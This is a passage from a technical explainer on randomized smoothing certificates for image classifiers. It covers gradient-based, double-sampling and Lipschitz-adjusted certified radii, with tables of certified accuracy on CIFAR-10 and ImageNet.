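On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, Mohapatra and colleagues report only small improvements in the general L2 radius, but significant ones for L1 perturbations and for L2 perturbations confined to one colour channel. The certified region is symmetric around the gradient and narrowest in the direction in which the vote falls fastest. An attacker who may change only one channel usually cannot move in that direction, so the certified radius can be larger.

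The difficulty is estimating the gradient. For an ImageNet image with p_A = 0.99, a direct estimate from 100,000 noisy copies has a random error of length about 0.12/σ, while the true gradient has length at most 0.027/σ. Mohapatra and colleagues say that direct estimates need a prohibitive number of samples. They designed more efficient estimators, which is possible because the L2 certificate needs only the gradient's length, not its 150,528 components. Even so, *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* describes the practical gains as relatively marginal and says they still require many samples.

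### A second noise distribution

*Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* instead runs f under one extra noise distribution and uses the extra votes only for the certificate, as Ettedgui and colleagues also propose.

In the ball example, sampling from a second distribution can raise the certificate to the full 13.6. Suppose this distribution is the same Gaussian noise restricted to the ball. f returns "panda" on every draw from it. Since the ball holds exactly 99% of the original noise and p_A is 0.99, f cannot return "panda" anywhere outside the ball. The two probabilities together therefore determine f. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* proves that, for any two-class classifier, a single extra distribution gives the true radius if it covers exactly the region of one class. Choosing that distribution, however, requires already knowing the region.

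Sampling removes most of the advantage. Suppose the classifier returns "panda" on all 50,000 draws from inside the ball. If we allow a one in two thousand chance of error, this proves only that "panda" fills at least 99.985% of the ball. The worst classifier can put the remaining 0.015% on the side that the noise moves towards, where it acts as a small half-space. We calculate a certified radius of about 3.6 in this case, which is well above 2.33 but far below 13.6. More draws would raise it very slowly, as they do for the ordinary certificate.

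The paper's theory makes a weaker assumption, that f makes no errors within a ball around x that holds some fixed share of the Gaussian noise. A test on ImageNet suggested that a well-trained network may satisfy this for a significant portion of images. When the assumption holds and the dimension is high enough, the method certifies a radius of at least 0.02σ√d. This expression equals 7.8σ at ImageNet's dimension but only 1.1σ at CIFAR-10's, which is less than the ordinary formula gives at p_A = 0.9.

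This result requires a different kind of noise for the smoothing itself. In high dimension, ordinary Gaussian draws all have nearly the same length: on ImageNet their squared length varies by about 0.4%. The generalised Gaussian noise in the paper's ImageNet tests has the same average squared length, but varies by about 50%, so many draws land much closer to the image. With ordinary Gaussian noise, the paper proves, no certificate can grow in proportion to √d. (The true radius for the ball grows only as the fourth root of d.)

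Both methods used 100,000 noisy copies of each image. The ordinary certificate used them all to estimate p_A, while the new one drew half from each distribution. The base classifiers were trained on images with the generalised noise. The first two rows below give the certified accuracy on 1,000 ImageNet images, at the best of three noise levels. The last row repeats the results of Cohen and colleagues with ordinary Gaussian noise.

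| Noise and certificate | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 2.0 | r = 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalised noise, p_A only | 47.0% | 33.2% | 13.7% | 3.6% |
| Generalised noise, two distributions | 48.4% | 35.3% | 18.7% | 5.7% |
| Ordinary noise, p_A only | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% |

With the generalised noise, the second distribution raises certified accuracy at every radius, by 5 points at radius 2.0. On CIFAR-10, it raises certified accuracy at that radius from 4.1% to 6.4%. But the generalised noise gives lower accuracy than ordinary noise, and the second distribution does not fully make up for the loss. According to the paper, ordinary Gaussian noise with strong training still does as well or slightly better.

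The gain also depends on how the network was trained. On networks trained with ordinary noise and then smoothed with generalised noise, the second distribution roughly doubled the radius. Training with the matching noise gave better certificates overall, but the second distribution then added less. The paper suggests developing training methods for the new certificate, since existing methods are all designed to produce a high p_A.

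Using two measurements also complicates the computation. The Neyman–Pearson lemma handles only one measurement. With two, the worst classifier depends on two thresholds, which must be found numerically for every image. For the generalised noise this is fast because it takes only one-dimensional integrals. For the larger families of distributions that Ettedgui and colleagues propose, finding the thresholds is a hard optimisation problem. They show that if the extra noise is Gaussian, each integral needs only two dimensions, the position along δ and the distance from that line.

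### A Lipschitz constant for the base classifier

The worst-case half-space classifier jumps from "panda" to "gibbon" at its boundary. If f instead returns scores with a known Lipschitz constant L, such a jump is impossible. A score needs a distance of at least 1/L to fall from 1 to 0, and the worst function is a ramp of that width. Delattre and colleagues derive the resulting certificate.

The ramp acts approximately like additional Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1/(L√12), so it enlarges the radius noticeably only if that standard deviation is not much smaller than σ. With L = 4.8, the additional standard deviation is 0.06, which enlarges the radius by about 12% at σ = 0.12 but by less than 1% at σ = 0.50.

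For ordinary networks, multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants gives a bound far too large to be useful. Delattre and colleagues compared this bound with gradient-ascent estimates of the steepest slope near each image.

| Network and training noise | Estimated local constant | Product of the layers' constants |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110, no noise | 235 | 23 billion |
| ResNet-110, σ = 0.50 | 19 | 9.7 billion |
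| LiResNet, no noise | 22 | 37 |
| LiResNet, σ = 0.50 | 4.8 | 6 |

LiResNet is designed to have a small Lipschitz constant, and using its guaranteed bound of 6 would enlarge the certified radius by about 8% at σ = 0.12. For ResNet-110 at σ = 0.50, even the estimate of 19 would add less than 0.1%, and the guaranteed bound would add nothing measurable. Training with noise makes both networks smoother, but this adds little to the radius after smoothing at the same noise level.

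Using this kind of knowledge has two further drawbacks. The smoothed classifier has to average scores instead of votes, because votes change abruptly at the decision boundary, and for some images averaging scores gives a much smaller radius than voting. Keeping L small may also make the network less flexible.

### The remaining gap in 2025

Delattre and colleagues used these constants to explain the gap between certified and attacked accuracy. They trained LiResNet on CIFAR-10 with noise of σ = 0.50, smoothed it with σ = 0.12, and tested it on 1,000 images, using 10,000 noisy copies of each. They computed certified accuracy with the ordinary radius and with a Lipschitz-adjusted radius, and compared both with the accuracy under a 40-step gradient attack. The adjusted radius gave a certified accuracy closer to the accuracy under attack.

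The adjusted radius is an estimate, not a certificate, as the paper makes clear. Gradient ascent can miss the steepest slope, so the true constant may be larger. The paper also estimates the constants only within 0.15 of each image, but noise with σ = 0.12 moves a CIFAR-10 image by about 6.7. A gentle slope close to the image does not limit how f behaves where the noisy copies lie. The experiment also favours the adjustment because it uses a smooth network and little smoothing noise, which is the case in which L matters most.

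Some of the gap they measured comes from sampling. With 10,000 copies, no image can have a certified radius above about 0.38 at σ = 0.12, so any robustness beyond that distance counts as missing regardless of the formula used. A related loss on ImageNet comes from dividing the permitted error among all 1,000 classes. Delattre and colleagues reduced this loss by merging the rare classes into groups, so the error was divided among only three to five bounds. For a unanimous vote over 10,000 copies, this raises the largest possible radius from about 3.0σ to 3.1σ.

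Delattre and colleagues write that the attacked accuracy is probably somewhat too high, because they did not attack the smoothed classifier directly and stronger attacks exist. The true robustness of their network lies between the certified and attacked curves, and a better attack would narrow the gap without changing the certificate.
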